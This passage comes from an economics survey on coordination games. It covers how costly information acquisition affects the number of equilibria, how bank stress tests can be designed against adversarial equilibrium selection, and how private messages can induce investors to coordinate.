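Let p be a player's average probability of attacking, taken over all values of θ. Raising s at one value of θ brings in the gain from attacking there. With entropy costs, it also makes the signal more expensive, at the rate μ[ln(s/(1 − s)) − ln(p/(1 − p))]. At the best rule the two are equal. Yang (2012), in the thesis *Flexible Information Acquisition in Strategic Situations*, proves that all players use the same rule in equilibrium, so s(θ) is also the size of the attack, and

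ln(A/(1 − A)) = (A − θ)/μ + ln(p/(1 − p))

To see how many values of A solve this at a given θ, solve for θ instead:

θ = A − μ ln(A/(1 − A)) + μ ln(p/(1 − p))

The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to A is 1 − μ/(A(1 − A)). Since A(1 − A) is at most 1/4, the derivative is never positive when μ is at least 1/4, and each θ has one solution. When μ is below 1/4, the right-hand side rises over a middle range of A, and some values of θ have three solutions.

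The last term is the same at every θ, so it moves the whole curve sideways without changing its shape. Players can't choose it freely, because p has to equal the average of the attack sizes that the equation produces, but Yang shows that every shape has a position at which this holds. So there are infinitely many equilibria whenever μ is below 1/4, provided the prior is wide enough for players to want some information.

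In the simplest of these equilibria, the attack is large below some cut-off and drops abruptly at it. The table gives the possible cut-offs when θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.6 and 1.6, a prior Yang uses in his numerical solutions. The middle column shows what the cut-offs would be if the last term were zero.

| Unit cost μ | Possible cut-offs with the last term at zero | Possible cut-offs in equilibrium |
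|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 to 0.94 | 0.05 to 0.95 |

The last term therefore does little to limit the number of equilibria here. It even slightly widens the range of equilibria, because players who attack more often on average find it easier to attack at any particular θ.

With a cut-off of 0.7 and μ = 0.1, 94 percent of players attack when θ is just below the cut-off, and about 0.1 percent attack when it is just above. The gain from attacking therefore falls from 0.24 to −0.70 at the cut-off, although θ hardly changes. This drop makes it worth paying to know which side of 0.7 θ is on, and everyone who pays for that information helps create the drop. A cut-off of 0.8 cannot be sustained at this unit cost of information. Just below it, even a unanimous attack would earn only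 0.2, so players would not pay enough to avoid mistakes. Their mistakes would shrink the attack and reduce the gain from attacking further.

Where the equation has three solutions, players can use any of them at each θ, which allows stranger equilibria. For example, they might attack in large numbers at θ = 0.45, hardly at all at 0.50, and in large numbers again at 0.55, because they all expect this pattern.

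When μ is above 1/4, the curve has only one shape, and with the prior in the table Yang finds a single equilibrium at μ = 0.3. A narrower prior brings back several equilibria for a different reason. If the prior is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, then at μ = 0.3 there is one equilibrium in which everybody always attacks and another in which nobody ever does. In both, the players are confident enough of being right that they acquire no information.

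### Cheap information and better outcomes

If players can choose only the precision of their signals, this game has a single threshold of 1/2 when precision is cheap. Everyone would gain from a unanimous attack at any θ below 1, but a player with a signal just under 1 expects about half the others to have higher signals and stays out. Yang points out that the players would do better if a third party saw their signals and told each player only whether their own signal was below 1, because they would then attack together.

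Players who choose what to learn don't need the third party, because they can learn the answer to that one question and nothing else. A cut-off close to 1 therefore becomes possible as μ goes to 0. But a cut-off close to 0 is also possible, so players who choose their information can coordinate well but won't necessarily do so.

In the regime-change game, where an attack either succeeds or fails, several equilibria exist however expensive information is. Yang proves this for a currency attack that earns 1 or loses 1. With c = 0.5 and the prior in the table, every cut-off between about 0.37 and 0.63 is possible even at μ = 1. In this game, the gain from attacking jumps at the regime threshold by itself, so players' attack probabilities jump there too.

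These results don't depend on the entropy formula. Yang gets several equilibria from any cost function that satisfies a technical condition, never assigns a higher cost to a less informative signal, and caps the cost of yes-or-no signals. Once the unit cost is low enough, players can acquire a signal that matches whichever cut-off the others use. But a modeller can make almost any rule the only equilibrium by assigning infinite cost to some signals. Szkup and Trevino's model in effect assigns infinite cost to every signal that isn't θ plus normal noise.

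### When behaviour cannot jump

That leaves open which signals have to be out of reach for a single equilibrium to survive. Morris and Yang (2022), in *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice*, answer that it is enough to rule out perfectly sharp distinctions. Players can still choose where to concentrate. The working paper, Morris and Yang (2021), sets out two conditions on the cost of a rule s(θ):

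- A rule that jumps at some θ is infinitely expensive, though rules that come as close to a jump as one likes are affordable.
- Moving a rule sideways by a small distance changes its cost by at most a fixed multiple of that distance.

If both conditions hold, then as the unit cost goes to 0, every equilibrium in which players attack less often at higher θ approaches the same cut-off. At that cut-off, a player who considers every attack size equally likely would be indifferent between attacking and not attacking, as in the basic global game. A further condition on costs extends the result to all other equilibria.

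Suppose information costs so little that each player's probability of attacking falls continuously from almost 1 to almost 0 within a narrow range of θ around some cut-off ψ. A player who shifts this rule slightly to the right attacks a little more often at each θ in that range, and the increase is largest where the rule falls most steeply. Because the other players use the original rule, the size of the attack also changes fastest there. The player's extra attacks are therefore spread evenly over all attack sizes between 0 and 1.

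In equilibrium, no investor can gain by moving their cut-off away from ψ in either direction. As the unit cost of information goes to zero, so does the effect of such a move on the investor's information cost. The gain from attacking at ψ, averaged over all attack sizes, must therefore be zero. When the payoff from attacking is A − θ, this average is 1/2 − ψ, so the cut-off is 1/2. In the regime-change game, the same condition gives the usual cut-off of 1 − c.

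If the rule jumps at ψ, either all the other players attack or none do. Whatever ψ is, a player loses by moving their own threshold in either direction, because moving it to the right adds attacks only where nobody else attacks, and moving it to the left removes attacks only where everybody else attacks.

The earlier paper *Coordination and Continuous Choice* (Morris and Yang, 2016) gives a second argument for the regime-change game. Suppose all players start from an equilibrium and move their rules to the right by the same distance. More of them then attack at each θ, so the regime threshold rises, but by less than the rules moved, because a stronger regime takes a larger attack to bring down. The best reply is a rule that is to the right of the original by about as much as the threshold rose, which is less than the first move. Each round of best replies therefore brings the players closer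 to the original equilibrium, and there is no second one.

An example with an exact solution shows how fast this happens. Let the cost of a rule be μ times its steepest slope, with μ = 0.0006, c = 0.4 and θ uniform between −0.5 and 1.5. The best slope is then 10. In equilibrium, everybody attacks below 0.56, nobody attacks above 0.66, and the share attacking falls linearly in between. The regime threshold is 0.6, the familiar 1 − c. If all players move their rules 0.1 to the right of equilibrium, the threshold rises by only 0.091. Their best response is to use rules 0.091 to the right of equilibrium, then 0.083, and so on towards zero.

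When information is easier to acquire, the rule is steeper and the return is slower. With a slope of 100, a move of 0.1 raises the threshold by 0.099. The threshold moves the full distance only if the rule has a true jump, and then the players have no reason to go back.

### How expensive the last distinction has to be

Morris and Yang also find a single cut-off in the limit when players could choose a jump but never want to, because a steep slope is almost as good and has a much lower cost. But if, as with entropy costs, sharpening a slope into a jump costs no more than a fixed multiple of the change in behaviour, every cut-off in the critical region is an equilibrium once the unit cost is low enough.

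They illustrate these cases with a cost that is a weighted sum, over all pairs of states, of how differently the player behaves in the two states. The weight is 1/d^α, where d is the distance between the states.

| Exponent α | What a jump costs | Cut-offs as the unit cost vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | It is infinitely expensive | One |
| A little below 2 | It is affordable but never worth buying | One |
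| Close to 0 | Little more than a steep slope | Any in the critical region |

The middle row depends on how fast the loss and the saving from replacing a jump with a slope shrink as the slope gets steeper. In one version of this cost, a slope of k reduces the player's payoff by an amount proportional to 1/k and reduces the cost by an amount proportional to 1/k^(2 − α). With α = 1.5, multiplying k by 100 divides the payoff loss by 100 but the cost saving by only 10. The saving therefore exceeds the loss when the slope is steep enough, however small the unit cost is.

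These results weaken Weinstein and Yildiz's objection that an economist can select almost any outcome by choosing suitable noise. Morris and Yang's players choose their own noise, and a wide range of cost functions leads to the same cut-off. But the choice of cost function now matters as the choice of noise did, so we need to know which information costs people actually face.

### Which cost is realistic

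Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, derive the cost of a signal from assumptions about producing information. They assume that two independent signals cost the sum of their separate costs, so that surveying 100 customers costs ten times as much as surveying 10, and that a signal that arrives only half the time costs half as much. Together with two technical conditions, these assumptions determine the cost of any signal, except for a weight on each pair of states that measures how hard they are to tell apart.

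If the states are numbers, two more assumptions determine the weights. The first is that the difficulty of telling two states apart depends only on the distance d between them. The second is that a measurement with a given normal error costs the same whatever the possible states are. The weight is then κ/d², where κ is a constant. With two possible states, a signal that is right 80 percent of the time costs about 42κ if the states are 0.4 and 0.6, and 100 times as much if they are 0.49 and 0.51. Under entropy costs, the signal costs the same in both cases.

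Morris and Yang describe another cost function that rules out jumps. Hébert and Woodford derive it from a model in which a player gathers evidence gradually and finds neighbouring states hard to tell apart. The cost depends on the square of the rule's slope. Where the prior is flat, the lowest possible cost doubles each time the range over which the player goes from always attacking to never attacking is halved, so a jump would have infinite cost.

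Pomatto and colleagues argue that their cost function gives more realistic predictions than entropy costs do, but they note that the two measure different things. In their newspaper example, entropy describes the reader's effort in taking in the contents, while their function describes the newspaper's cost of gathering them. The distinction matters for crises because a trader can easily tell from a published figure whether a central bank's reserves are 49.9 billion or 50.1 billion, but an analyst estimating a bank's hidden losses cannot make such a fine distinction at any reasonable cost. Investors can therefore plausibly coordinate on a sharp cut-off when the fundamental is a published number, but much less plausibly when they have to estimate it. A published number is also visible to everyone, which is itself a source of multiple equilibria.

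Perception experiments show both patterns. Dewan and Neligh showed people a screen of red and blue balls and asked about the mixture. Similar proportions were harder to tell apart, as distance-based costs imply. Dean and Neligh asked people which letter appeared most often on a screen. Letters have no natural order, and there was less evidence that some pairs of states were harder to tell apart than others, which is closer to what entropy-based costs imply. In an earlier study, Jazayeri and Movshon asked people which side of a reference direction moving dots were heading toward. Participants concentrated on directions near the reference, but their ability to tell the two sides apart disappeared as the direction approached it. Since θ is a quantity, the ball and dot experiments are the better guide, but these tasks measure eyesight and attention under pressure, not financial research.

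Goryunov and Rigos (2022), in *Discontinuous and continuous stochastic choice and coordination in the lab*, tested whether jumps in the probability of investing affect which equilibrium players reach. Participants in a two-player investment game chose a cut-off, shown as a vertical line on the screen, and then saw the state as a dot. The line stayed visible for some participants, so they could see exactly which side the dot fell on, and disappeared for others. Without the line, the probability of investing changed gradually with the state, and average play was consistent with the risk-dominant equilibrium. With the line, the probability jumped, and average play was closer to the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. This supports the link between jumps and the choice of equilibrium, but because the experimenters supplied the line, it doesn't show which distinctions people would choose to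 make themselves.

Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, look for predictions that hold under any flexible cost function that assigns a higher cost to more information. They find that in most games, an economist cannot tell from behaviour alone whether players chose their information or simply had it. Welfare does differ, because players who choose their information also bear its cost, so the best policy depends on whether they chose it.

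### Learning what the others know

In the models so far, players could buy signals about θ but not about one another. Denti (2023), in *Unrestricted information acquisition*, lets them buy both, so a player can also learn, for example, what a rival's analysts have concluded. He keeps the entropy cost that led to many equilibria in Yang's model, and finds that with a finite number of players, there is again a single outcome as information becomes cheap.

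His result covers potential games, in which a single function v of the state and everyone's actions describes every player's incentives. When one player changes action, v changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. In a two-player version of the game above, an attacker earns 1 − θ if the other player also attacks and −θ otherwise, so v is 0 if neither attacks, −θ if one does, and 1 − 2θ if both do.

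In equilibrium, the probability of each combination of actions is proportional to e^(v/μ) times each player's average probability of taking their action in that combination. Suppose the prior is symmetric around 1/2 and both players attack half the time. At θ = 0.4 and μ = 0.1, both attack with probability 88 percent, neither does with probability 12 percent, and only one does with probability below 1 percent. Lowering μ to 0.05 raises the probability that both attack to 98 percent. As μ goes to 0, the players settle on the combination with the highest v. They both attack when θ is below 1/2 and both stay out when it is above, which is the risk-dominant choice. With signals about θ alone, they could have coordinated on a cut-off of 0.3 and stayed out at 0.4.

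Denti attributes this to the mistakes players most want to avoid. A player can mistakenly stay out when the other attacks, or attack when the other stays out. At θ = 0.4, the first mistake lowers the player's payoff by 0.6 and the second by 0.4, so players put more effort into avoiding the first, which pushes both towards attacking.

The certainty of the outcome depends on the entropy formula. For a broader family of costs, Denti shows only that players choose an action at least as often as usual in states where it is risk dominant. Hoshino, building on an earlier version of Denti's paper, found that suitable cost functions can select any equilibrium of the game with known payoffs. Denti replies that these functions are somewhat arbitrary, while economists, statisticians and information theorists already use the ones he considers. In some other games, his concept gives no prediction because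 no equilibrium exists. Suppose one player wants to match the state and a second wants only to match the first. When information costs are low, there is no equilibrium, because the second player would acquire information about the first, who has no reason to acquire any about the second.

The number of players matters too. Morris and Yang argue that Denti's result would not carry over to a large population, because the errors in individual players' signals about θ would cancel out and the total attack could reveal θ exactly. Players who can acquire information about the total can then match it as closely as they like, and many cut-offs become possible again.

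## A regulator who publishes a stress test

Investors can get some of their information from bank regulators, who publish the results of stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. A good result can stop a run, but because everyone sees it, it can also bring back multiple equilibria.

In this version of the regime-change game, the status quo is a bank and the attackers are creditors who withdraw their money. The creditors have a flat prior and private signals with normal noise of standard deviation σ. Since c is 0.4, every bank with θ below 0.6 fails without a test.

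The regulator chooses a disclosure rule before she learns θ and must then follow it, so the rule fixes what each announcement reveals about θ. The central bank that defended its currency chose its policy after learning θ, so what each policy revealed depended on the equilibrium. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) shows when a sender gains from committing to a rule, even though the receiver knows the rule and draws the right conclusions from it. The regulator also has to tell everyone the same thing. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) notes that giving different audiences different information may be unlawful.

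The rule doesn't determine how creditors respond. If the regulator could count on the best equilibrium, she would announce only whether θ is above 0, and creditors would stay with every bank that can be saved. A cautious regulator instead assumes adversarial selection, meaning that creditors play the equilibrium that is worst for her. She does so because she can't choose the equilibrium, and a run on a large bank may do too much damage to risk.

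### Failing the weakest banks

In *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (Goldstein and Huang, 2016), a policy maker commits to abandon the regime whenever its fundamentals are below a certain level. Players who see the regime still standing infer that its fundamentals are at least that strong, so they are less likely to attack. The equivalent for banks is a stress test that fails every bank with fundamentals below a cut-off b and passes the rest.

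A pass tells creditors that θ is above b, just as surviving an attack did in the repeated game. The same equation therefore shows whether a run could still bring down banks up to some strength t. To rule out every such run, the regulator needs b to be higher than

t − σ[Φ⁻¹(t/(1 − c)) − Φ⁻¹(t)]

for every t between 0 and 1 − c. The lowest cut-off that works is just above the largest value of this expression.

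| Noise in creditors' signals | Lowest cut-off that stops every run |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.425 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Almost none | 0.60 |

When σ is 0.5, the test saves nearly every bank in the critical region that would otherwise have failed, but when σ is 0.01, it saves hardly any.

The regulator has less influence over well-informed creditors because they learn little from her announcement. Suppose b is 0.3, and consider a creditor with a signal of 0.5 who expects banks below 0.5 to fail. Before the result, she puts the chance of failure at 50 percent. If σ is 0.5, a pass rules out many of the weak banks she thought possible, and the chance drops to 24 percent, so she stays. If σ is 0.1, she was already almost sure that θ was above 0.3, so the chance drops only to 49 percent. That is still above 40 percent, so she withdraws.

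The flat prior exaggerates the benefit of noisy signals, because a creditor who knows little then gives a lot of weight to values of θ far above 1. Suppose instead that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2, and that creditors have no private signals. They all hold the same beliefs, so a run is possible unless a pass implies at least a 60 percent chance that θ is above 1. To rule out a run on banks that pass, the regulator has to fail every bank with θ below 1/3.

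### How an extra grade can cause a run

Telling creditors more can cause more banks to fail. Suppose σ is 0.5 and b is 0.1, so that creditors stay with every bank that passes. Now suppose the regulator splits the pass into two grades, "adequate" for banks between 0.1 and 0.9 and "strong" for those above. Everyone who sees "adequate" knows that the bank would fail if everyone withdrew. Universal withdrawal is therefore an equilibrium, and under adversarial selection every adequate bank fails, including those between 0.6 and 0.9 that would have survived without any test.

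Galvão and Shalders (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Crises and Central Bank Communication*, prove a general version of this point for a central bank that announces an interval containing θ. A bank that plans for the worst equilibrium never needs more than two intervals. Full disclosure is then a poor choice because it leads to an attack at every θ except where even a successful attack would be unprofitable.

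### Acting alike on different beliefs

Galvão and Shalders consider only intervals. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, allow any public rule, including random announcements and rules that pass some weak banks while failing stronger ones. Their players decide whether to invest, which corresponds to staying with the bank here. Inostroza and Pavan assume that players behave in the worst way that survives iterated deletion of dominated strategies, which in this game is also the worst equilibrium.

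They first show that the regulator loses nothing by using a rule that makes all creditors act alike. Under any rule, she can work out whether the bank would survive the worst equilibrium for each θ and each announcement, and add this prediction to her announcement. If she predicts failure, everyone knows that a unanimous withdrawal would bring down the bank, so in the worst equilibrium everyone withdraws.

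If she predicts survival, creditors rule out the states in which the bank would have failed and leave the relative odds of the others unchanged. Withdrawing would have been the better choice in the states they rule out, so staying becomes more attractive to every creditor. This holds at each round of deletion, so anyone who would have stayed before still stays. The bank therefore survives in every remaining state, and since all creditors can work this out, they all stay. The "adequate" grade had the opposite effect because it ruled out the strongest banks, which had given creditors a reason to stay.

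The same banks fail as before, but creditors no longer make mistakes. Without a test and with σ at 0.5, a bank at θ = 0.65 survives, but 56 percent of its creditors withdraw needlessly. If the regulator passes every bank above 0.6, none of them withdraw. Creditors would still stay if the cut-off were somewhat lower, so she can lower it and save more banks.

The regulator should leave creditors uncertain about θ and about one another's beliefs, even though they all act alike. With σ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, a creditor whose signal is above 1.11 stays even if she expects everyone else to withdraw, because she thinks θ is at least 60 percent likely to be above 1. If all such creditors stay, banks with θ above 0.76 survive, which persuades creditors with signals above 0.83 to stay, and so on until all creditors stay. If the regulator announced that θ was 0.7, no creditor would think θ might be above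 1, and this chain could not start.

Inostroza and Pavan extend the result to cases in which later shocks partly determine whether the bank survives. The regulator then announces whether staying would be profitable on average. She loses nothing by doing this as long as her interests don't differ too much from the creditors'.

### When a pass or a fail is enough

Inostroza and Pavan show that a rule that makes everyone act alike needs only one kind of pass if a higher private signal is always better news about θ, whatever the regulator has announced. Normal noise has this property. Creditors with higher signals are then more optimistic, so in the worst equilibrium each creditor withdraws if their signal is below some cutoff.

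Suppose two different announcements each persuade everyone to stay. Then, whatever cutoff the other creditors use, a creditor at that cutoff must prefer to stay after either announcement. If the regulator merges the two into a single "pass", this creditor's expected gain from staying is an average of two positive numbers, so she still stays.

The argument fails if an announcement can reverse who is more optimistic. In one of Inostroza and Pavan's examples, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 2, and each creditor gets one of two signals, H or L. H is more common than L in some ranges of θ and less common in others. Suppose a creditor stays only if she thinks the bank is at least 52 percent likely to survive (c = 0.48). If the regulator announces only that θ is above 0, every creditor thinks θ is 50 percent likely to be above 1, so a run remains possible.

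The regulator can prevent it by also announcing whether θ is "intermediate", between 5/6 and 7/6, or "extreme". If θ is extreme, creditors with H think it is 53 percent likely to be above 1, so they stay even if they expect to be alone. There are enough of them for the bank to survive whenever θ is above 1/3. Creditors with L think that is 73 percent likely, so they stay too. If θ is intermediate, creditors with L are more optimistic than those with H. They think θ is 67 percent likely to be above 1, so they stay, and those with H can then safely stay too. The regulator therefore saves every bank with θ above 0, whether it announces "intermediate" or "extreme".

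*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2026) bounds the value of an extra message in persuasion problems in general. Adding one message to the k a sender already has raises her best payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times its current value. The bound is loose for a pass-or-fail test, where k = 2, because it allows a third message to triple her payoff.

### When a simple cut-off is best

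Even when the regulator needs to announce only a pass or a fail, the best test may fail some banks that are stronger than others it passes. Passing a weak bank makes a pass less reassuring, but how much less depends on the creditor's signal. When σ is 0.1 and b is 0.425, the creditor who comes closest to withdrawing has a signal of about 0.57. A bank with θ = 0.45 is about 5.6 times as likely to produce that signal as one with θ = 0.35. The regulator could therefore fail a few banks around 0.45 and pass more than five times as many around 0.35 without making a pass less reassuring to her.

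A regulator who wants to save as many banks as possible might therefore make this trade. She won't if the stronger banks are much more valuable to her. Inostroza and Pavan's condition for a simple cut-off compares any two banks θ₀ < θ₁ in the critical region that would fail if everyone with a signal below x withdrew. Let V(θ) be the regulator's gain from saving a bank and p(x | θ) the probability density of the signal x. With fixed payoffs, the condition is

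V(θ₁)/V(θ₀) > p(x | θ₁)/p(x | θ₀)

for every relevant x. It requires her gain to rise quickly with θ, and more quickly when signals are precise. Goldstein and Huang's policy maker wants only to raise the chance of survival, so V is constant and the condition fails. Inostroza and Pavan show that in the same setting, rules without a single cut-off do strictly better.

A second condition is that the creditors who matter most can't rule out values of θ below 0. To see why, suppose the errors in private signals are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. If creditors expect banks below 0.6 to fail, the undecided creditor has a signal of 0.62, so she already knows that θ is at least 0.52. The lowest single cut-off that stops every run is therefore just above 0.52, say 0.521.

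But this creditor doesn't care how the regulator grades banks below 0.52. The regulator can also pass banks between 0.44 and 0.46 without causing a run. If θ is 0.45, about 36 percent of creditors can tell from their low signals that the bank is in this weak group. The bank would survive if all of them withdrew and the others stayed. The others do stay, because they can't rule out that θ is above 0.521.

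When noise is normal, V is constant and signals are precise, the best test passes all banks with θ above about 0.6 and divides those below into many narrow bands that alternately pass and fail. If it passed a wide band of weak banks, creditors with precise signals would be nearly certain that θ was in the band, and nearly certain that the others knew this, so a run would again be possible.

A test like this would be hard to use. The regulator would need to know exactly how precise creditors' signals are, and would have to explain to a bank why it failed when a weaker one passed. These complications arise only when there are many creditors with private signals. A simple cut-off is best if creditors have no private signals, or if there is a single creditor who wants the bank to survive as much as the regulator does.

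### A regulator who cannot commit

Once the regulator knows θ, she may want to break her own rule. Suppose σ is 0.5, b is 0.06, and a bank has θ = 0.03. If creditors trust the test, a pass would save the bank. But if she passes every bank with θ above 0 and creditors come to expect this, they learn from a pass only that θ is above 0. In the worst equilibrium, all banks with θ up to about 0.51 then fail. If creditors expect her to pass insolvent banks too, they learn nothing from a pass, and the failure threshold returns to 0.6.

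Even a regulator who can't lie may need to commit to a disclosure rule before learning θ. In Galvão and Shalders' version without commitment, the central bank can release only credible information but decides what to release after learning θ. If speculators interpret any vague statement pessimistically, the bank has to disclose θ in full, and it may end up worse off than if it couldn't release any information.

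Commitment can also be partial. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank reports on the state of the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and its report is right three times out of four. A firm that reads a good report therefore thinks the economy is 75 percent likely to be good. If political leaders can replace the report with a good one a third of the time, the firm's estimate drops to 62.5 percent.

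Commitment may be unnecessary when information can be released repeatedly. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), in *Informational Puts*, study a designer who can release public information at any time while players coordinate. She stays silent as long as they choose the action she prefers, and releases "asymmetric and inconclusive public information" if they start to lose faith. Under this policy, the only equilibrium gives her the best outcome she could have reached even if equilibrium selection had favoured her. Following the policy is also in her interest at each point, so she doesn't have to bind herself in advance. A regulator who publishes one test result before a sudden run can't respond with more information in this way.

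### Several audiences and banks that can speak for themselves

*Persuading Multiple Audiences* (Inostroza, 2023) models a stress test that both investors and short-term creditors read. A bank sells claims on a risky asset to investors to raise cash, and the creditors then decide whether to run. The regulator publishes information about the asset. Investors pay less if they think the bank may fail, which leaves it with less cash and makes failure more likely.

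A simplified case shows why this favours detailed disclosure about weak banks. Suppose a bank that raises an amount P survives with probability 0.3 + 0.7P, and investors pay the value of its asset times that probability. The bank then survives with probability 35 percent if its asset is worth 0.2, 46 percent if it is worth 0.5, and 68 percent if it is worth 0.8. Now let there be equal numbers of banks with assets worth 0.2 and 0.8. If the regulator gives them all the same grade, investors value each asset at 0.5, and 46 percent of the banks survive on average. If she gives the two groups different grades, 52 percent survive on average.

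A bank with a good enough asset can raise enough cash to persuade all its creditors to stay, so disclosing more detail doesn't help. Inostroza concludes that the regulator should be transparent about banks with poor assets and opaque about those with good ones. This differs from the advice to use a single pass grade because investors who set a price respond to each piece of news, while creditors only choose whether to withdraw.

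Inostroza also finds that promising to publish more in a crisis can make a bank more likely to fail than if the regulator never published anything. If the market expects the regulator to calm creditors later by publishing the bank's liquidity, the bank has less reason to dilute its shareholders by raising cash in advance.

Banks can also release information themselves. If the strongest banks proved that their θ was above 1, the rest of the passing group would be in the same position as the "adequate" banks. Quigley and Walther (2024), in *Inside and Outside Information*, find that a regulator should aim for "public speech and private silence" by designing tests that give firms a reason to stay quiet. In the simple game, a pass does this because a bank that passes faces no withdrawals and gains nothing by proving that it is stronger. In practice, strong banks might still disclose their strength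 to borrow more cheaply.

### Stress tests in practice

Inostroza and Pavan think that announcing a pass or fail along with further information is broadly consistent with common practice. But regulators often publish more detail than the single-pass result supports. In 2009, American regulators published stress test results for individual banks, and many economists and officials credit those tests with restoring confidence during the financial crisis. This seems to count against the single pass, though the detail alone may not have calmed creditors, because the US government had also offered capital to banks that fell short.

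*Stress Tests*, an article from the Smith School of Business, summarizes another explanation, by Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta. In good times, publishing each bank's results could set off runs on the weaker banks. In a crisis, creditors may run on all the banks unless they can tell which are sound. The researchers also identify a commitment problem. If the regulator publishes individual results only in bad times, publishing them signals that times are bad, so she may be tempted to stay silent when disclosure would help most.

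Inostroza cites several studies that found stress tests reveal more about weaker banks, and another that found American banks' regulatory filings are more informative when their assets perform badly. These results fit his theory, though they might also arise because there is more to discover about a troubled bank.

Publishing the method in advance makes it easier for outsiders to check that a regulator follows her rule. Zhao (2023) reports that the Federal Reserve used to describe only the broad framework of its tests but had since moved towards releasing key variables and some equations. Full disclosure of methods had become common in Europe. Knowing the models helps banks understand their risks, but it also helps them manipulate the information they report. The models above leave out this manipulation because their regulator learns θ directly.

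The models also take the precision of creditors' signals as given. Heitz and Wheeler, in *Bank Stress Test Disclosures, Private Information Production, and Price Informativeness*, examine the years 2015 to 2017, when American banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets had to publish some results of their own stress tests. They are concerned that such disclosure might discourage investors from doing their own research and make share prices less informative. In the flat-prior example, less research would make the regulator's test more effective, because creditors with noisier signals are easier to reassure. But regulators would also learn less from share prices.

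## A designer who sends each player a private message

A designer who can message each player separately can make the players uncertain about one another and use that uncertainty to make the action she wants the only reasonable one. A regulator who tells all creditors the same thing has to work with the uncertainty they already have about one another.

### The electronic mail game

The method goes back to Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), where this kind of uncertainty hurts the players. Two players exchange messages and confirmations about whether a joint risk is worth taking, until a message gets lost. Because a player who has received nothing plays safe, both play safe however many messages arrive.

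This happens even if messages rarely get lost. With a 1 percent chance of loss, a player who gets no reply thinks it slightly more likely than not that her own message got lost, since a reply can get lost only if her message arrived. She therefore plays safe too if she would lose at least as much by acting alone as she would gain by acting together. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players, and that it may hold when players choose whether to communicate.

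The chain spreads caution because its first player has good reason to be cautious, but a designer can instead start a chain with a player who has good reason to act.

### Two investors and three answers

Two investors each decide whether to put money into a project. With probability 0.25 the state is good, and investing pays 1 whatever the other does. Otherwise the state is bad, and investing pays 1 if both invest and −3 if only one does. Staying out pays 0. The investors don't know the state. The designer wants both to invest as often as possible, and commits to a rule for sending them messages about the state.

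If the designer can count on the players to play her favourite equilibrium, she needn't tell them anything. An investor who expects the other to invest earns 1 in either state, so both always invest. But both staying out is also an equilibrium, since a lone investor would lose 2 on average.

Under adversarial selection, a public message works only if it persuades each investor to invest even when the other stays out. If q is the probability of the good state after the message, this requires

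q − 3(1 − q) > 0

so q must exceed 3/4. The designer can send an encouraging message whenever the state is good and in some bad cases too, as long as these are less than a third as likely as the good ones. That adds at most 1/12 to the 0.25, so both invest with a probability of up to one third.

Private messages do better because each investor can rely on the other's message as well as on the state. In this example, the designer sends odd numbers to investor 1 and even numbers to investor 2, with the probabilities in the table.

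| Messages sent | State | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | good (0.25) or bad (1/12) | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| 3 and 2 | bad | 1/9 | 0.444 |
| 3 and 4 | bad | 1/27 | 0.481 |
| 5 and 4 | bad | 1/81 | 0.494 |
| All later pairs | bad | 1/162 | 0.500 |

In the remaining cases, she tells both that the state is bad and that they should stay out.

An investor with message 1 thinks the state is good with probability 3/4, which is just enough to make investing alone worthwhile. An investor with message 2 thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the other has message 1 and will invest, which is again just enough. An investor with message 3 knows the state is bad but thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the other has message 2. The same reasoning applies to every higher number. To make investing strictly better at each step, the designer has to make each bad case slightly less likely than in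 the table, so she can come as close to one half as she likes without reaching it.

Rubinstein's players turn down a joint venture that both know to be profitable. By contrast, investors with messages 3 and 4 invest even though both know that the state is bad, because each earns 1 when both invest.

No other scheme can beat one half. Take any scheme and suppose that both investors at first plan to stay out whatever message they get. Let them revise their plans in turn, each switching to investing on a given message as soon as this strictly pays. The process ends at the worst equilibrium. Now add up what the two gain at the moment each switches. In the good state, each gains 1, for a total of 2. In the bad state, whoever switches first loses 3 and whoever follows gains 1, for a total of −2. Since every switch pays on average, given the message, the overall sum must be positive. If both invest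 in the bad state with probability b, then

2 × 0.25 − 2b > 0

so b is below 0.25 and both invest less than half the time. Getting only one investor to invest in the bad state would cost 3 instead of 2, and bring in one investor instead of two.

Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020), in *On Information Design in Games*, solved a similar symmetric game with two investors and two states. They treat the designer as directly choosing each investor's beliefs about the state, about the other investor's beliefs, and so on. They first work out which combinations of beliefs messages can produce, then look for the best one for the designer. This extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's single-receiver method to games and works under various assumptions about which equilibrium the players choose.

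### Why recommendations are not enough

If the designer replaced all the numbers with the word "invest", the scheme would fail. Each investor who received the recommendation would think the good state had a probability of one half. Investing alone would then lose 1 on average, so both could again stay out. The numbers matter because investors learn from them how far along the chain they are.

Economists usually assume that a designer needs only to recommend actions that players are willing to take. *What it is to Obey* (2026) shows that this shortcut is valid in all finite games of incomplete information if and only if the designer assumes that players choose her preferred equilibrium. When everyone knows the payoffs, so that messages can only coordinate actions, recommendations are also enough for a designer who assumes that players choose the equilibrium she likes least. Zeng's *Persuasion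 of Interacting Receivers* gives conditions for a broader shortcut, in which a sender sorts information into categories and discloses only something about the category, whatever rule selects the equilibrium.

### Sequential obedience

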